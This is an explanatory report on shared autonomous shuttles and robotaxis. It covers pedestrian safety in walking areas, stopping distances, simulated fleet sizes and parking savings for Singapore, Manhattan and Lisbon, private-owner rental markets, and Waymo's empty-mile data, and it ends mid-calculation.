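# Shared autonomous vehicles in pedestrianised spaces and as last-mile links to transit: expected benefits and pedestrian safety

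## What shared autonomous vehicles are and why they would drive among pedestrians

A shared autonomous vehicle (SAV) is a driverless vehicle that many people use, either one party after another or several parties at once. The term includes robotaxis and low-speed shuttles. A robotaxi is a car that passengers hail by app. It usually carries one party at a time, on ordinary roads at normal traffic speeds. A low-speed shuttle is a small automated bus or pod that usually follows a fixed route at a top speed of about 10 to 25 km/h. Engineers disagree on the upper limits of the shuttle category. *Simulation of Autonomous RoboShuttles in Shared Space*, a study by Gasper, Beutelschieß and colleagues from Bosch and TU Dresden, gives such vehicles 4 to 12 places and a top speed of 20 to 40 km/h.

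Much of the interest in shuttles is in using them for the last mile, the stretch between a station or other transit hub and the place where a traveller's journey starts or ends. A shuttle covering the last mile may drive on the same paving as pedestrians for the whole trip, whereas a robotaxi encounters them mostly at crossings and kerbs.

### Level 4 and the operating domain

Whether a vehicle counts as driverless depends on who must act when something goes wrong. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard most of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives with varying amounts of help. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a component fails, or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions the system can handle, the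 system itself brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". A bus carrying passengers without a driver therefore needs Level 4, because nobody on board is responsible for taking over.

A Level 4 vehicle can drive itself only within its operational design domain: the places, speeds, weather, hours and road features for which the developer designed the system. All these conditions must hold at once, so a shuttle designed for dry daylight on one promenade is outside its domain on the same promenade in snow. SAE International gives as one example of Level 4 a vehicle that follows a set route inside a university campus. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits beyond those of a competent human driver. AVSC's *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*, guidance from an industry consortium, gives developers a vocabulary for explaining a system's domain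 to public agencies. It is intended for fleet-run Level 4 vehicles rather than private cars.

A city can learn little from the automation level alone about how hard the driving is. Airport people movers have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everyone off the track. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. For a slow vehicle, a square full of people is close to the opposite of the closed airport track. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the system is supposed to do, not according to test results.

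Many shuttles in trials have also had a safety operator, a person on board or at a remote desk who can stop the vehicle or take control of it. Läll, Kalda and colleagues (2021) reported in *Sohjoa Last Mile* on a pilot in Tallinn, part of a project on how to run shuttles without a safety operator. Remote staff can assist the system or drive the vehicle themselves. A remote assistant gives advice, such as a new path around roadworks, while the system keeps driving. SAE International does not count remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes, as automation.

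### Three kinds of street

A pedestrianised area is a street, square or campus that a city or landowner reserves mainly for walking, with exceptions for certain vehicles. In *Safety-configuration of Autonomous Bus in Pedestrian Zone*, Jan and Berns (2021) explain that in Germany, delivery vehicles and residents may usually enter such zones, but people on foot have priority and vehicles must keep to walking pace. Jan and Berns equipped a ten-passenger driverless bus for the campus of the technical university in Kaiserslautern.

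Designers of shared spaces remove kerbs, markings and signs so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians use one surface and settle priority among themselves. Vehicles belong there as much as pedestrians do, and they may travel faster than walking pace. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026) gives 15 km/h as the Dutch speed limit for such spaces.

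A car-free street that still carries buses is closer to an ordinary road. The city bans private cars, but buses, and often taxis and delivery vans, keep a carriageway with kerbs, signals and marked crossings. Market Street in San Francisco is an example. Pedestrians on such streets have priority only at certain points, and a vehicle that hits them is likely to be heavier and faster than a shuttle. The name "car-free" could also be a hazard, because people who expect no cars may look less carefully before stepping off the kerb.

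Researchers often don't distinguish between these types. Gasper and colleagues, for example, used "shared space" for a closed company campus where the only vehicles were shuttles. But movement data suggest the distinction is worth keeping. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Structured versus Unstructured Environments based on Pedestrians' and Vehicles' Motion Trajectories*, took five sets of recorded tracks, computed thirteen features for each (such as speed, share of time spent standing and directness of path), and used an algorithm to divide the data into two clusters. One cluster contained four scenes from the Stanford campus, mostly away from roads. The other contained ordinary German intersections and three recordings from shared spaces. So people in a designed shared space moved more like people beside a road than like people on a campus walkway.

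The result is based on limited data, because Stanford was the only example of its kind. When the researchers accounted for differences between datasets, directness of path was the only pedestrian feature that still predicted the cluster. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a vehicle that coped with a shared street will also cope with a pedestrian zone.

### The case for bringing them there

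The argument for SAVs in walking areas starts from the fact that a private car is parked most of the day. If people share vehicles, fewer are needed for the same trips, so the city needs less parking and can use the land for something else. Shared vehicles can also carry people to and from stations, which makes rail and bus travel practical for more people. Many destinations near stations are on campuses, squares and shopping streets, so vehicles that serve them will have to drive where there is no separate road for them.

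*Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and Worrall, 2022), a study of a pod in Sydney, sets out the whole argument in its introduction. For the first step, it relies on the roboticist Marco Pavone, whose models for New York and Singapore showed that the required fleet would be much smaller than the number of vehicles in use. For the third, it cites work by Yap and colleagues on whether train travellers would choose automated vehicles for the last mile. It describes the fourth step as likely but cites no source for it.

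Gasper and colleagues reasoned that shuttles can enter shared space because they are slow. *Simulated Pedestrian Modelling for Reliable Testing of Autonomous Vehicle in Pedestrian Zones* (Berns, Jan and Kleen, 2021) states that authorities want autonomous vehicles in pedestrian zones for deliveries and cleaning as well as for passengers. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) lists a shared space, a sea promenade and a pedestrian zone among the places where pilots have already run in Oslo.

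Any step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. A small fleet may still drive many kilometres, including empty miles, which vehicles drive without passengers on the way to a pick-up or while waiting. Shared vehicles free up parking land only if people give up their cars and the city then repurposes the space. A shuttle to the station takes no car off the road if its passengers used to walk. And a vehicle could often stop at the edge of a pedestrian zone, instead of entering it, and let its passengers walk the last hundred metres.

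In *A transport justice approach to integrating vulnerable road users with automated vehicles*, Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2022) favour shared over privately owned automated vehicles because a policy review found that sharing was the most common measure with benefits for equity. They also warn that wide adoption could raise traffic volumes and take street space away from people who walk and cycle. Any space lost this way would offset the land gained from reduced parking.

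A simulation by Gasper and colleagues suggests that shuttles help least where the most people are walking. They modelled up to eight shuttles, each with twelve places and a top speed of 20 km/h, on Bosch's research campus in Renningen. Pedestrians' travel times improved in the morning and evening, but not at lunchtime, because the shuttles kept having to slow down behind or steer around the crowds walking to the cafeteria. The software ruled out collisions by design, so the study provides no evidence on safety.

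### What the New South Wales report found

Hoggenmueller and colleagues supported their concern about safety by citing a government report that, they wrote, had noted a scarcity of research on pedestrian safety in shared spaces. That report, the Centre for Road Safety's *Shared paths* (2015), published by the transport authority of New South Wales, has a narrower subject, paths that pedestrians share with cyclists and that motor vehicles do not use. It found "very little research specifically addressing pedestrian crash risk on shared paths" compared with footpaths.

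The report's explanation for the gap is relevant here, although its findings are not about automated vehicles or shared streets. According to the report, studies of pedestrian safety had concentrated on collisions with motor vehicles at intersections and crossings. A pedestrian zone has neither intersections nor crossings. Hoggenmueller and colleagues point to the same bias in research on external displays, the lights and symbols that an automated vehicle can use to signal to people nearby. They cite a review by Dey and colleagues, which found that most of this work also dealt with crossings.

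The report's own field study recorded 2,408 encounters between cyclists and walkers on twelve paths, with eight near misses and one collision, which injured nobody. The cyclists averaged 18.4 km/h, and only about one in ten slowed down to pass. The low collision count is weak evidence that a ten-seat bus would be safe on such paths, because a bus is wider and heavier than a bicycle and cannot swerve as a cyclist can.

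### How a shuttle detects a person and stops

A shuttle's laser scanners measure distances in every direction many times a second by sending out pulses of light and timing the reflections. Some vehicles also have cameras, which help tell a person from a bollard. Software groups neighbouring points from the scans into objects, then tracks each object's position to work out its speed and heading, for example when a pedestrian is walking towards the shuttle's path.

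The software then has to forecast where the pedestrian will be. The simplest method assumes she will keep walking in the same direction. Li and colleagues trained a more elaborate model on 51 volunteers, who walked through a virtual copy of Delft's shopping streets while one or two shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The model uses two seconds of a walker's positions and speeds, together with the distance to the shuttle, to predict the walker's probable positions over the next two seconds, each with a margin of uncertainty. Its prediction for the end of those two seconds was off by 24 cm on average. Adding the direction of the walker's gaze and facts about the encounter, such as the approach angle and whether the shuttle would yield, cut that error by about 8 per cent.

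An error of 24 cm is small compared with the roughly one metre of clearance the volunteers kept from the shuttle. But it is an average from trials in which a person walked alone to a marked goal. The gaze data also came from a headset, whereas a vehicle on a real street would have to estimate attention from the way a person's head is turned.

The planning software uses the forecast to compare the woman's probable path with the shuttle's and determines whether the shuttle should continue, slow down, steer or stop. Some designs vary the response with distance. *Adaptive Interaction Field Framework for Risk-Aware Navigation* (2025) describes a minibus with three zones around it. In the outermost zone the vehicle only makes its presence known, in the next it communicates openly with pedestrians, and in the innermost it takes emergency measures. An early forecast allows a gentle stop. The yielding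 shuttles in the Delft experiment began to slow 12 m from the walker. Stopping from 15 km/h over that distance requires a deceleration of only about 0.7 m/s², which standing passengers would hardly notice.

Jan and Berns added a separate layer of safety hardware to their bus because forecasts can be wrong and software can crash. Safety-certified laser scanners at the front and rear monitor a warning field that reaches up to 40 m and a protective field that reaches up to 4 m. Sensors on the motor and steering select the shape of the fields, which are longer at higher speed and bent to one side in a turn. When anything enters the protective field, the scanner's signal breaks a low-voltage circuit, which cuts power to the motors and closes the emergency brakes. Electricity holds these brakes open, so a dead battery also stops the bus.

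The same circuit runs through emergency buttons, a wireless stop switch, the door contacts and pressure-sensitive bumpers. It also breaks if the bus reaches 8 km/h. Jan and Berns report that the bus braked immediately in their tests, but they left the results out of the paper, saying that hardware tests of this kind were not suited to inclusion.

### What is harder without kerbs, crossings and lanes

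The layout of an ordinary road makes pedestrians easier to predict, because people on the pavement will probably stay there and those who mean to cross will probably use a crossing. Without that layout, a person can move in almost any direction from almost any point. In the campus scenes that Golchoubian and colleagues analysed, people stopped more often, changed speed more and took less direct paths than people near roads, and more of them were standing around. It is hard for a model that extrapolates from motion to predict where a person standing still will go.

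The angle of an encounter also matters. Most experiments have people cross in front of a vehicle at right angles, but Li and colleagues also had the shuttle approach from partly behind or partly ahead of the walker. People strayed from a straight line by an average of 25 and 27 cm respectively, about twice the 13 cm at a right angle. They let the shuttle pass closest, at about 99 cm, when it came from partly ahead, where it was easiest to see. The researchers suggest that people who see the vehicle early commit to crossing and accept a tighter margin.

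In narrow places, a protective field long enough for safety also covers bushes, walls and people walking alongside, and the bus stops for all of them. Jan and Berns therefore reshape the field at tight corners. Each such adjustment reduces false stops but leaves a blind spot where the bus could miss a real obstacle.

Training data are scarce too. Golchoubian and colleagues found no recordings of pedestrians and vehicles together in places like shopping malls or airport terminals. They reasonably expect a model trained on one kind of environment to do worse in another, but they did not test this.

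### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed in metres per second, t the delay between the hazard's appearance and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground the vehicle covers at full speed while sensors, software and brakes respond. The second is the braking itself, and it grows with the square of the speed. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 3 m/s²:

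| Speed | Before braking starts | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 0.83 m | 0.46 m | 1.3 m |
| 12 km/h | 1.67 m | 1.85 m | 3.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 4.17 m | 11.57 m | 15.7 m |

Both assumptions are debatable. Gasper and colleagues gave their simulated shuttles a reaction time of 0.1 s, which seems optimistic for both sensing and braking. A car on a dry road can brake more than twice as hard as the assumed 3 m/s², but a bus that brakes that hard risks throwing standing passengers to the floor. *Evaluating Safety Envelop for Bus-VRU Interactions* treats this risk as a limit on the manoeuvres a bus can make, and adds a second limit based on how safe people outside the bus feel. The second limit alone lengthened the minimum safe distance by between 5 cm and 4.2 m, depending on speed and manoeuvre.

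The table helps explain the design of the Kaiserslautern bus. On the same assumptions, the bus needs about 1.9 m to stop from its 8 km/h cut-off, well within a 4 m protective field. The field would be barely long enough at 12 km/h and far too short at 30 km/h.

Low speed also makes a collision less harmful. A vehicle at 30 km/h has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 6 km/h. Even a small shuttle is far heavier than a person, so a collision accelerates the person almost instantly to near the vehicle's speed, and that speed largely determines how severe the impact is. But even a slow vehicle can knock over an elderly person, who may break a hip on the paving, and it may run over anyone who falls in front of it while it is still moving.

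Low speed cannot prevent every collision. If a child steps out from behind a kiosk 2.5 m ahead, a shuttle travelling at 6 km/h stops with more than a metre to spare. At 12 km/h, it is still moving at about 9 km/h when it reaches her. At 30 km/h, it hits her before the brakes take effect. Better prediction would not help, because the shuttle cannot detect her movement until she appears.

An operator can address this by limiting a shuttle's speed according to the clear space ahead. To be sure of stopping within 1 m, on the same assumptions, a shuttle can go no faster than about 5 km/h. That is ordinary walking pace, so the shuttle would save time only for people who cannot comfortably walk the distance. Someone could still step out half a metre in front of it or walk into its side.

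## Simulated fleets for Singapore, Manhattan and Lisbon: how few vehicles, how much land

Marco Pavone and others take records of trips that people already make and calculate how few shared driverless vehicles a city would need to serve them. Their estimates range from a tenth to about 70 per cent of the existing vehicles, largely because they counted different trips and compared the results with different fleets.

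### The smallest possible fleet

A fleet has to supply as many vehicle-hours as its passengers use up. The smallest fleet that can do this is

N = λT

where λ is the number of trips per hour and T is the average time, in hours, for which one trip ties up a vehicle. T includes the ride itself and the empty drive to the next passenger. Suppose people request 6,000 trips an hour, each ride lasts 15 minutes, and the vehicle then drives empty for 5 minutes. Each trip ties up a vehicle for a third of an hour, so the city needs 2,000 vehicles. A planner who forgot the empty driving would buy only 1,500. They could serve 4,500 trips an hour, and the queue would grow by 1,500 people every hour.

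Some empty driving is unavoidable because trips are lopsided. Imagine a suburb and a centre 10 km apart. Of every 100 morning trips, 70 start in the suburb but only 30 end there. Forty vehicles then have to drive back empty for the next passengers, which adds an average of 4 km to each trip. Zhang, Spieser and colleagues, in *Models, Algorithms, and Evaluation for Autonomous Mobility-On-Demand Systems*, include this distance in the formula:

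m ≥ λ(d + E)/v

Here m is the number of vehicles, d the average trip length, v the average speed, and E the least empty driving per trip that would restore the balance. Mathematicians call E the earth mover's distance, by analogy with the least work needed to reshape a heap of soil, here from the pattern of the drop-off points into that of the pick-up points. It is zero only when pick-ups and drop-offs have the same geographical distribution. E is a theoretical minimum, whereas Waymo's service in California provides a measured figure for empty driving.

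A fleet of exactly the minimum size would give terrible service. Requests come in bunches, and without spare vehicles the fleet could not clear the queue from one busy quarter of an hour before the next.

The wait also depends on how far away the nearest free vehicle is. If free vehicles are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√ρ), where ρ is the number of free vehicles per square kilometre. That distance is 500 m with one free vehicle per square kilometre, 250 m with four and 125 m with sixteen. Each further cut in waiting time therefore requires many more vehicles than the last.

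### Singapore: every trip on the island

Spieser, Treleaven and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand*, sized a fleet to replace all personal transport in Singapore, including buses and trains. Each vehicle would carry one party at a time. The trips came from a 2008 survey in which members of 10,840 households reported their journeys on one weekday. The researchers scaled these up to about 6 million trips a day for the whole population. They took speeds from a week of GPS records for more than 10,000 taxis.

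The formula gave a minimum of 92,693 vehicles, or one for every 12 households. This is too few in practice, because the formula divides the whole day's driving by the distance a vehicle can cover in a day. It therefore allows a request made in the morning rush to wait until night, when the roads are quiet. Spieser and colleagues warned that waits with a fleet this small would be unacceptable.

To find a workable fleet size, researchers divided Singapore into 100 regions and simulated a dispatcher redistributing empty vehicles every half hour. With 250,000 vehicles, average peak waits reached about 30 minutes, which they considered comparable to ordinary rush-hour delays. With 300,000, peak waits stayed under 15 minutes.

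Singapore had 779,890 passenger vehicles in 2011. The study's headline result is that a fleet a third of this size would be enough, but this implies waits of nearly half an hour at the worst time of day. Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give the share as "less than 40%", which fits the larger fleet of 300,000. Even 15 minutes is a long wait for someone who now has a car outside the door.

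Spieser and colleagues expected the total distance driven to rise even with fewer vehicles, because of empty trips. Judging by their figures, the rise could be large. Average trip length varied between 6.5 and 13.3 km over the day, so 6 million trips a day would total between 39 and 80 million km before any empty driving. Singapore's existing passenger vehicles, at 19,000 km a year each, cover about 41 million km a day.

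This comparison is rough and may overstate the increase, since the survey recorded trips per person and would count a family in one car several times. But the model puts every bus and train passenger in a car while assuming that traffic moves as fast as it does now. If the extra cars slowed traffic, v in the formula would fall and the city would need a bigger fleet.

### Manhattan: taxi trips only

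*Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems for Future Urban Mobility* (Pavone, 2016) presents the Singapore results alongside a study of Manhattan. The Manhattan study uses data on 439,950 taxi trips that began and ended there on 1 March 2012. Pavone grouped the start and end points into 100 stations, which passengers would reach by walking about three minutes.

In the busiest hour, from 7 to 8 pm, passengers made 29,485 requests. With 8,000 vehicles, about 95 per cent of passengers would find one waiting at the station. That calculation assumes that passengers who find no vehicle give up, so Pavone also ran a simulation in which they wait for the next one. With 7,000 vehicles, the average wait in the worst hour stayed below 5 minutes, and with 8,000 it fell to 2.5 minutes.

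New York had about 13,300 taxis at the time. Pavone attributed 85 per cent of them, or about 11,300, to Manhattan, in line with its share of trips. The fleet of 8,000 is roughly 70 per cent of the Manhattan total.

The Manhattan study covers taxis, which are already shared, so it is not evidence that shared vehicles can replace private cars. The reduction in fleet size comes from coordination, because a central dispatcher can send empty vehicles to where passengers will want them, whereas drivers who search for their own fares compete with one another. Spieser and colleagues point out that their method applies equally to human drivers who coordinate in this way, so much of the reduction might not require automation. The smaller fleet also frees little parking, since working taxis are parked for little of the day.

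Neither study modelled congestion. Pavone did a preliminary analysis of it on an artificial network of nine stations, with 500 random patterns of demand. Empty vehicles raised the average use of the roads, but in most cases they added no traffic to the busiest road, because they travelled mainly on quieter routes. This is mildly reassuring about traffic jams, but less so for people who live or walk on the quieter routes.

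### Lisbon: shared rides against single rides

The most detailed of these simulations is *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD. A board of companies funded it, and Michelin and Nissan took part. The researchers used a travel survey and the real road network to simulate about 1.2 million weekday trips within the city of Lisbon.

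The simulation used fixed rules to assign each trip a mode of travel. People walked or cycled if the trip was under 1 km. They took the metro if there was a station near both ends and the trip required at most one change of train. Shared vehicles carried everyone else, including all former bus passengers. A dispatcher had to provide a vehicle within five minutes. In some scenarios strangers rode together, and picking up others could lengthen a passenger's ride by no more than 20 per cent. In the rest, each vehicle carried one passenger at a time. The researchers ran both versions with and without the metro, then repeated all four with half of the car trips still in private cars.

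The table gives the four full-replacement scenarios and the best and worst of the mixed scenarios. The baseline is 203,000 cars, of which 60,000 are on the road at the morning peak and up to 160,000 are parked at the same time.

| Scenario | Fleet, all day | Share of present cars | Car-kilometres per weekday | Cars on the road at peak | Most cars parked at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rides, with metro | 21,120 | 10% | +6% | 21,105 | 8,901 |
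| Shared rides, no metro | 25,917 | 13% | +22% | 25,867 | 11,563 |
| Single rides, with metro | 34,082 | 17% | +44% | 33,975 | 17,110 |
| Single rides, no metro | 46,249 | 23% | +89% | 46,011 | 25,621 |
| Half private cars; shared rides, with metro | 158,667 | 78% | +30% | 54,565 | 121,311 |
| Half private cars; single rides, no metro | 217,162 | 107% | +91% | 80,189 | 166,035 |

Sharing rides reduces the number of vehicles needed more than keeping the metro does, so a pooled fleet without the metro is smaller than a single-ride fleet with it. Closing the metro still adds 5,000 vehicles to the pooled fleet and 12,000 to the single-ride fleet.

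The headline reduction of 90 per cent compares the fleet with all the cars in Lisbon, most of which are parked even in the rush hour. At 8 am, there would be 65 per cent fewer cars on the road, but each would travel far more, about 190 km a day. Between 7 and 10 am, car-kilometres rise by 9 per cent in the best scenario and by 103 per cent with single rides and no metro. The International Transport Forum judged only the first increase manageable.

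Much of the extra distance comes from carrying bus passengers in cars. These passengers account for about 30 per cent of all car-kilometres in the pooled scenarios and nearly half in the single-ride ones. The rest of the increase comes from empty driving and, in the pooled scenarios, detours. However, the baseline excludes buses, which the researchers estimate make up 13 per cent of Lisbon's vehicle-kilometres. If buses were counted, total traffic in the best scenario might not rise.

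Some of the extra traffic goes onto the smallest streets, because cars that stop at every door have to use them. At 8 am, cars used 16.7 per cent of these streets' capacity in the baseline, 21.9 per cent in the best scenario and 36 per cent in the worst. The researchers warned of more conflict with people walking and cycling in places that had little traffic before.

The baseline of 203,000 cars calls for some caution because it exactly matches the number of parking spaces in the city, 153,000 on the street and 50,000 off it. The same report gives an ownership rate of 217 cars per 1,000 residents, which implies only about 123,000 cars. Commuters' cars might explain the difference. If only residents' cars are counted, the smallest fleet would be 17 per cent of the present number and would replace about eight cars in ten rather than nine.

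Daily trips per vehicle are a better basis for comparing the three cities. Singapore's 300,000 vehicles would each make about 20 trips. In Lisbon's nearest equivalent, the single-ride fleet without the metro, each would make about 24. The two models therefore roughly agree, even though Singapore's fleet is 38 per cent of the city's cars and Lisbon's is 23 per cent. That gap comes more from the baseline car counts than from how well the fleets perform. Manhattan's vehicles would each make 55 trips, because taxi trips there are short and close together.

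None of the three studies simulated SAVs as a last-mile link. In the Lisbon model, travellers make each trip either entirely by metro or entirely by shared vehicle. Pavone lists last-mile service as a subject for future research, and other researchers have since simulated feeder services.

### How much land parking would release

In all four full-replacement scenarios for Lisbon, the parked vehicles would fit into the existing garages and car parks, so the city could remove every parking space on the street. At 10 m² each, the 153,000 spaces cover 1.53 million m², or almost 20 per cent of the street area between the kerbs. With shared rides and the metro, the city could also do without about 40,000 off-street spaces. At 30 m² each, including lanes and ramps, these would free another 1.2 million m². With single rides and no metro, it could do without only about 24,000.

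Some of this land is already spare, since about 43,000 of the spaces are empty even at the busiest time, when 160,000 cars are parked in Lisbon. The estimate also doesn't allow for the kerb space passengers would need to get in and out, although the fleet would carry hundreds of thousands of them a day.

Street parking disappears only if all private cars do. In the best mixed scenario, 121,000 cars still have to park at the busiest time, at least 71,000 of them on the street. *Exploring the Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Parking Demand*, another simulation, reports a reduction in parking demand of up to 90 per cent, but only among people who adopt the service, and at a low market share.

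Kumakoshi (2021) simulated the main island of Okinawa in Japan and found that parking demand fell most in residential areas in absolute terms, and most in office areas in proportion. Much of the freed space may therefore be outside people's homes rather than in the shopping streets where a city might want wider pavements. Empty vehicles also added to congestion, especially at the edge of the city.

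The International Transport Forum recommended that cities assign freed street space to specific uses, such as wider footpaths or cycle tracks, because experience showed that the benefits would not follow automatically. Cities can do this with their own streets, but off-street car parks often belong to private owners, who will redevelop them only if it pays.

Streetsblog SF's *Why AVs Probably Won't Revolutionize Parking in Dense Cities* (2023) describes a Waymo-funded study by Larco and colleagues. They modelled three San Francisco neighbourhoods with parking demand reduced by 20 to 80 per cent, and asked whether each car park's size and the local property market would make an apartment building worthwhile. The results were discouraging, even though land in the city is extremely expensive.

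### What the fleet models take for granted

All three fleet studies keep the number of trips fixed. But Spieser and colleagues also estimated that travelling in Singapore would cost about half as much with a shared fleet as with a private car, $0.92 per kilometre against $1.72. These figures include the value of people's time, and much of the saving depends on how the researchers set it. They valued an hour of riding at 20 per cent of the median wage, because passengers can work or rest, and an hour of driving and related chores at 67 per cent on average. If their estimate is even partly right, people will travel more and the fleet will have to grow in proportion, as they acknowledged. The Lisbon study left out both costs and additional demand.

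SAVs may also draw passengers away from rail. *Developing a Dynamic Mobility Model for Backcasting Applications (2025)* adds 700 SAVs a year to a simulated region for 15 years while total travel stays constant. As the fleet grows and its service improves, fewer people take the train. The operator then runs fewer trains, which makes rail even less attractive. The Lisbon simulation could not show this effect because its rules kept people on the metro even if they would have preferred a door-to-door car. Without those metro trips, Lisbon would need a larger fleet.

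The smallest Lisbon fleet also depends on people accepting strangers in the car. Bus passengers would mostly gain, since they would wait less and travel more directly. Former car drivers, whose cars the fleet is supposed to replace, would spend 8 per cent longer on their journeys, even after the researchers counted three minutes for finding a parking space as part of the car trip. If everyone insisted on riding alone, the fleet would need 61 per cent more vehicles, and car-kilometres would be 44 per cent above today's level instead of 6 per cent.

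Raising passengers' maximum wait from five to ten minutes helped only a little, shrinking the fleet by 11 per cent and cutting car-kilometres by 3 per cent at best.

Probably not everyone would give up their car. *Optimal Planning of Parking Infrastructure and Fleet Size for Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, by Choi and Lee, cites a survey in which just over a quarter of people said they would do so if SAVs were available. It also cites estimates that one SAV could replace 1.93 to ten private cars.

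In the mixed scenarios simulated for Lisbon, half of the car trips stay in private cars. Car-kilometres rise by between 30 and 91 per cent, and in two of the four cases the city ends up with more cars than before. The researchers removed the buses in these scenarios too, so half of the former bus passengers end up in private cars. A city that introduced SAVs gradually and kept its buses would probably do better. Pooling would still work less well with fewer customers, since fewer of them would be going the same way at the same time.

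A more recent paper, *Exploring influential factors of fleet and parking management* (Lin, Zhang and Kondor, 2026), simulates how reservation times, the longest permitted wait, the number of requests and the balance between origins and destinations jointly affect fleet size and parking demand. A planner who knows these factors for her own city has little need for a general rule that one SAV replaces ten cars.

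### When private owners rent out their vehicles

The fleet studies assume that one dispatcher controls all the shared vehicles. But people who own a driverless car could rent it out between their own trips, and Tesla has said it wants to let customers add their cars to its robotaxi network. Li and Zardini (2026), in *To Own or Not to Own?*, built a mathematical model of such a market to work out whether it would increase or reduce the number of privately owned cars in a city. They used American data on travel and vehicle costs, but the market is hypothetical.

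People in the model differ in how much of the day they need a car. An owner can use her car whenever she likes unless she has rented it out. She pays for the car and earns money when others use it, but renting it out adds wear and tear and sometimes means she doesn't get it back in time. A non-owner pays fares, waits for pick-ups, and uses other transport when no car is nearby. The two groups depend on each other, since owners supply the cars and non-owners pay to ride in them. Li and Zardini solved for the points at which nobody would gain by switching.

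Renting affects ownership in two opposite ways. Some people give up their car because they can now use someone else's. Others, who hardly drive, buy one purely as an investment. Such a purchase pays off when

h × a > c

where h is the number of hours a day for which the car carries paying passengers, a the owner's net income per hour, and c the daily cost of the car. In the main example the fare is $18.75 an hour, the platform keeps a quarter, and running costs are $6 an hour. The owner is left with about $8, less the cost of driving to pick-ups. A car that costs $42 a day must then carry paying passengers for more than five hours a day.

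At that price, in an area with 20 potential users per square kilometre whose travel is spread over 12 hours, the share of the population that owns a car falls from 34.4 to 22.9 per cent. About 24 per cent give up their cars and 12.4 per cent buy one to rent out.

Car ownership rises in dense markets where driverless cars are expensive and people travel at all hours. When cars are expensive, few people own one for their own use, so each car on offer gets more customers. Density keeps pick-up drives short. Investors can then buy more cars than other people give up. When everyone travelled within the same eight hours, owners could spare their cars for less time, and ownership fell in every market that survived. With a four-hour window, no market formed.

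This sensitivity to timing calls for caution, because the model averages conditions over the day and has no rush hour. Wang, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*, simulated a city in which private owners supplement a platform's own vehicles. When they cut the number of private owners to 1 per cent of their benchmark, the platform served fewer requests, and short trips in the city centre tended to get lower priority. They suggest that owners may need their cars when passengers want rides. Many last-mile trips are short and fall in the rush hour, so they would be among the first affected.

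A platform would have little reason to keep ownership down. Li and Zardini searched for the fares and commissions that earned the platform the most, and these did not reduce ownership in any of their experiments. When a driverless car cost $30 a day more than an ordinary one, these fares and commissions raised ownership by about 6 percentage points.

A limit on how many hours a day owners may rent out their cars, meant to deter investors, could also increase car ownership. In one of the simulated markets, the strictest limit raised ownership by about 14 percentage points because it removed rides that had allowed other people to live without a car. A moderate tax on every driverless car worked better, as long as enough cars remained to carry the people who gave theirs up. At higher tax rates, the rental service collapsed, and any further fall in ownership came from the tax alone.

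## Waymo in California, 2023 to 2025: what a real driverless fleet has shown

The fleet models for Singapore, Manhattan and Lisbon had to estimate how far shared vehicles would drive empty. Waymo's commercial service now provides a measured figure. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, began full-time robotaxi service in San Francisco in August 2023 and later expanded to Los Angeles. It must report its mileage every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

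*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up the filings from August 2023 to December 2025. Over those 29 months, Waymo's cars completed 13.8 million trips, carried 19.3 million passengers and drove 86.3 million miles (139 million km).

### How far the cars drive empty

The filings divide driving into three periods. In Period 1, the car has no booking and is repositioning or waiting for a request. Period 2 is the drive to a confirmed pick-up, and Period 3 is the ride. Abdelhalim counts the first two as empty driving, or "deadheading".

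The cars had a passenger on board for about 54 per cent of all miles. The share was 36 per cent in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. It was about 58 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the website Platform Aeronaut's table of the filings, though some of those monthly figures are incomplete.

Dividing the monthly totals in that table by the number of trips shows where the improvement came from:

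| | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in the month | 72,595 | 541,378 | 1,257,187 |
| Miles with a passenger, per trip | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Miles driving to the pick-up, per trip | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Miles waiting or repositioning, per trip | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 48% | 49% | 57% |
| Minutes between passengers | 37 | 27 | 19 |

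Abdelhalim reports that empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 in the first month to 2.9 in December 2023 and about 2.8 at the end of 2025. Since December 2023, the share of miles driven with passengers has risen because rides have become longer, probably as a result of Waymo's expansion into suburbs and onto freeways. The cars now spend half as much time between rides but drive just as far between them.

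The monthly totals do not show where or when the cars drove empty, so researchers cannot use them to check Pavone's preliminary finding that empty vehicles mostly take quieter roads. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports, and those parts stay redacted while the regulator reviews the claims.

### Passengers per mile

Dividing passengers by trips gives 1.4 people per ride. If the length of a ride does not depend on the size of the party, the average number of passengers per mile driven, counting empty miles, is

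0.54 × 1.4 ≈ 0.76

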